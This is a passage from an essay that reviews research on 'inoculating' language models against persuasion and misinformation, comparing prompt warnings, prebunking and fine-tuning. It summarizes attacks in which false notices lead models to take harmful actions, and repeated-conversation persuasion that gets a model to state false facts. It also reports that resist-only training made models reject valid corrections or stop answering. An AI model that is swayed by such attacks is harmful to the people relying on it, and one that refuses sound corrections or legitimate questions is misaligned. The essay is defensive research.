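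Rating a notice probably works more like a warning than a commitment, because it draws the model's attention to the message rather than to its own answer. The ratings were also only weakly related to what the models did. Depending on the model, they followed between 27% and 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy.

### Warnings and refutations in the prompt

Kanaan and colleagues also ran the closest test so far of threat and refutation in models. Before the notice, some models read a plain warning about misinformation, others read a prebunking message built around false notices like those in the test, and a third group read unrelated text of similar length. The table shows how often each model took the harmful action and how often it carried out genuine requests with and without the warning.

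| Model | Harmful: unrelated text | Harmful: warning | Harmful: prebunking | Genuine: no warning | Genuine: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 53% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73% | 52% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

The warning helped four of the five models, and the prebunking message never did better than the warning. But the models faced new notices immediately after the treatment, and refutation alone also failed against new arguments when McGuire's students had only minutes to find reasons of their own. Models have no equivalent of a longer wait between reading a prompt and answering it. These results therefore may not contradict McGuire's main result, in which refutation gave most of the protection.

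The warning also made models less willing to act on genuine requests. Compared with no warning, *d′* for actions fell from about 1.8 to 1.4 for Gemini and from 1.1 to 0.7 for Llama. Those drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped either model distinguish true notices from false ones when it acted. The credibility ratings did become more accurate, so looking only at ratings would make the warning seem more effective than it was.

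In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) turned threat and refutation into a prompt that has a model analyze the malicious intent behind a text before judging it. Across five models, this prompt beat competing prompts at detecting English disinformation by an average of 9%. The researchers did not measure whether the models became harder to persuade, so the same gap limits what they can claim.

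None of these experiments varied the strength of the example attack. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models changed more answers when users' objections included fuller reasoning, even if it was flawed, though length alone may explain this. Stating an argument briefly, as McGuire did, might therefore weaken it for models too. Bad logic may also weaken an argument. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports a study in which models were less likely to accept false medical claims that came with a logical fallacy, for most kinds of fallacy.

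### Training models to resist persuasion

Refutation looks much more useful in training. Kanaan and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices paired with the right action. Comparison models received the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. The researchers then tested all the models on 204 real attacks from fact-checking archives and scam text messages.

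| Model and test | No extra training | Genuine notices only | False and genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rates the message first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% |
| Gemma 9B, rates the message first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% |

Training on refused attacks greatly reduced these rates of harmful action, especially when the model also rated the message. Llama still did nearly as much useful work, but Gemma carried out only 84% of genuine requests, compared with 99% after training on genuine notices alone. Without the rating step, Llama's improvement varied so much between three training runs that it could be chance.

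Huang and colleagues had less consistent results. They trained each of their six models on 400 conversations in which it had given up a correct answer, teaching it to identify the persuasive tactic and keep the answer instead. GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 98.6% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rose only from 13.1% to 13.7%. Instructing the models to keep correct answers under persuasion raised the same three scores to 95.0%, 72.1% and 39.2%. Training takes more work than adding an instruction, but it did no better for three of the six models.

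They also tested only misleading arguments, so a model that never changed an answer would look perfect. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) show why this matters in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions and recorded how each conversation would have continued after different replies. From these they built pairs of better and worse replies, some for resisting a wrong argument and others for accepting a right one. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B after training on one kind of pair or both.

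| Training | Adopts misinformation | Keeps right answers under bad arguments | Accepts good corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both, in balance | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

A model trained only to resist misinformation rejected most good corrections. In some runs it stopped answering questions at all, which is why it also did poorly in the middle column. Balanced training made the model slightly less resistant to misinformation but improved everything else.

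Tan, Chin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on refutations of misleading arguments and on replies that accepted valid corrections. Its accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. They report that this balanced training made the model both more resistant to misleading arguments and more open to correction, while training it only to resist did not do both.

"Model immunization," proposed by Raza and colleagues, is the proposal that borrows most openly from vaccination, but it has the least evidence of this kind. They want developers to make it a standard stage of training, with labeled falsehoods as 5–10% of the fine-tuning text. Developers would store the falsehoods separately to keep them out of ordinary training data, and add "booster" doses as new rumors appear. Small models trained this way rejected more false claims, but nobody argued with the models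 afterward or tested the boosters. Raza and colleagues describe the case as mainly conceptual and warn that an immunized model might refuse legitimate questions about vaccines.

The word "immunizing" causes some confusion. According to HealthExec, Sander van der Linden and another Cambridge researcher have also called for immunizing models, but they recommend inoculation prompting, which Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested and which does not involve refuting anything.

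### New arguments and fading resistance

Trained resistance extends to new claims. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on trivia and found less misinformation on other sets of questions, and Kanaan and colleagues trained on invented notices and tested on real attacks. In both cases much of the setting stayed the same. The real attacks, for example, used the same simulated tools as the training. Tan, Chin and colleagues used new questions but the same persuasive techniques. A new kind of argument is a harder test, and the results for jailbreaks suggest that training would protect less against it.

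Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that whether their balanced model changed an answer depended almost entirely on the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. A simple statistical model using only those two probabilities predicted its choice about 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference.

If a model judges an argument by comparing it with what it learned in training, filtering a subject out of the training data removes the basis for the comparison. The model might then be easy to mislead about that subject, even though it has little dangerous information to reveal. Nobody has tested this on filtered models.

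How resistance fades is the least studied part of the analogy. A model's weights don't change in storage, so its resistance can't fade with time alone, the way people's does. It could fade over a long conversation or after further training. Kanaan and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and the other persuasion experiments lasted five turns or fewer.

### Where the analogy breaks

McGuire's students believed the truisms before the treatment, and his theory explains how to protect an existing belief. A model at the start of pretraining has no position to protect. If its data includes a bad argument and a reply, that text helps form the position. The benefits of explanations and refusals in pretraining may therefore come from ordinary teaching rather than inoculation. The analogy fits better after post-training, when the model already gives consistent answers and refusals.

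Attackers who have a model's weights can also retrain it, which no persuader can do to a person. Even benign retraining can weaken a model's resistance, as it did in Kanaan and colleagues' comparison group, which was trained only on genuine notices. A person who had learned to spot scams would not lose that skill after a week of paying real invoices.

An attacker without the weights can still start a new conversation, in which the model has no record of having refused. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026), an attacking model had eight separate conversations in which to make DeepSeek-Chat state a false fact. It succeeded for 96% of 50 subjects. The researchers attribute this to the model having no earlier refusals to stay consistent with. They may be right, but repetition alone could explain the figure. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three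 chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (2/3)^8, or about 96%.

The analogy also applies to only one sense of "safety", a model's beliefs about what is harmful, and not to the other, its lack of dangerous knowledge. A person can condemn the use of a nerve agent without knowing how to make one, because the reasons against poisoning people don't depend on the chemistry. McGuire's findings concern beliefs, so they give no reason to teach anyone how to make the agent. At most they support including arguments for and against using such weapons in the training data, which a developer could do while filtering out the methods.

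### Testing the analogy's best prediction

Defenders of the analogy can accept all this and still find it useful, because it predicts that practice in answering attacks should help more than repeating approved views. The experiment with notices fits this prediction, since training on refused attacks made models safer and training on good examples alone made them worse. But the good examples taught the models to carry out requests, whereas McGuire's supportive essays gave reasons for a belief, so a fair test needs a closer equivalent of those essays.

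A developer could start with one post-trained model, choose positions it already holds about equally firmly, and fine-tune four copies on the same amount of text:

- neutral text on other subjects
- arguments for the positions
- brief arguments against the positions, each with a full reply
- half of each kind of argument

The developer would measure agreement before and after the training, then have another model argue against each position, sometimes with the arguments from the training and sometimes with new ones. If models behave like McGuire's students, the second copy should agree most strongly before the attack, and its agreement should fall more during it. The fourth should resist new arguments best. If the second copy's agreement falls no more than the third's, the analogy's main prediction fails for models.

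The test should also include positions on which the model is wrong and the attacker is right, because otherwise stubbornness would look like success. Repeating it after fine-tuning on harmless data would measure decay. If about half of the answers change under attack, detecting a ten-point difference between two copies with 80% probability takes about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 390

questions per copy, as well as several training runs of each.

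To isolate the effect of sheltering, a developer would have to pretrain two small models on corpora that differ only in whether they include arguments against the chosen positions. The developer would also need to replace the missing arguments with other text on the same subjects, so that the sheltered model didn't know less about those subjects.
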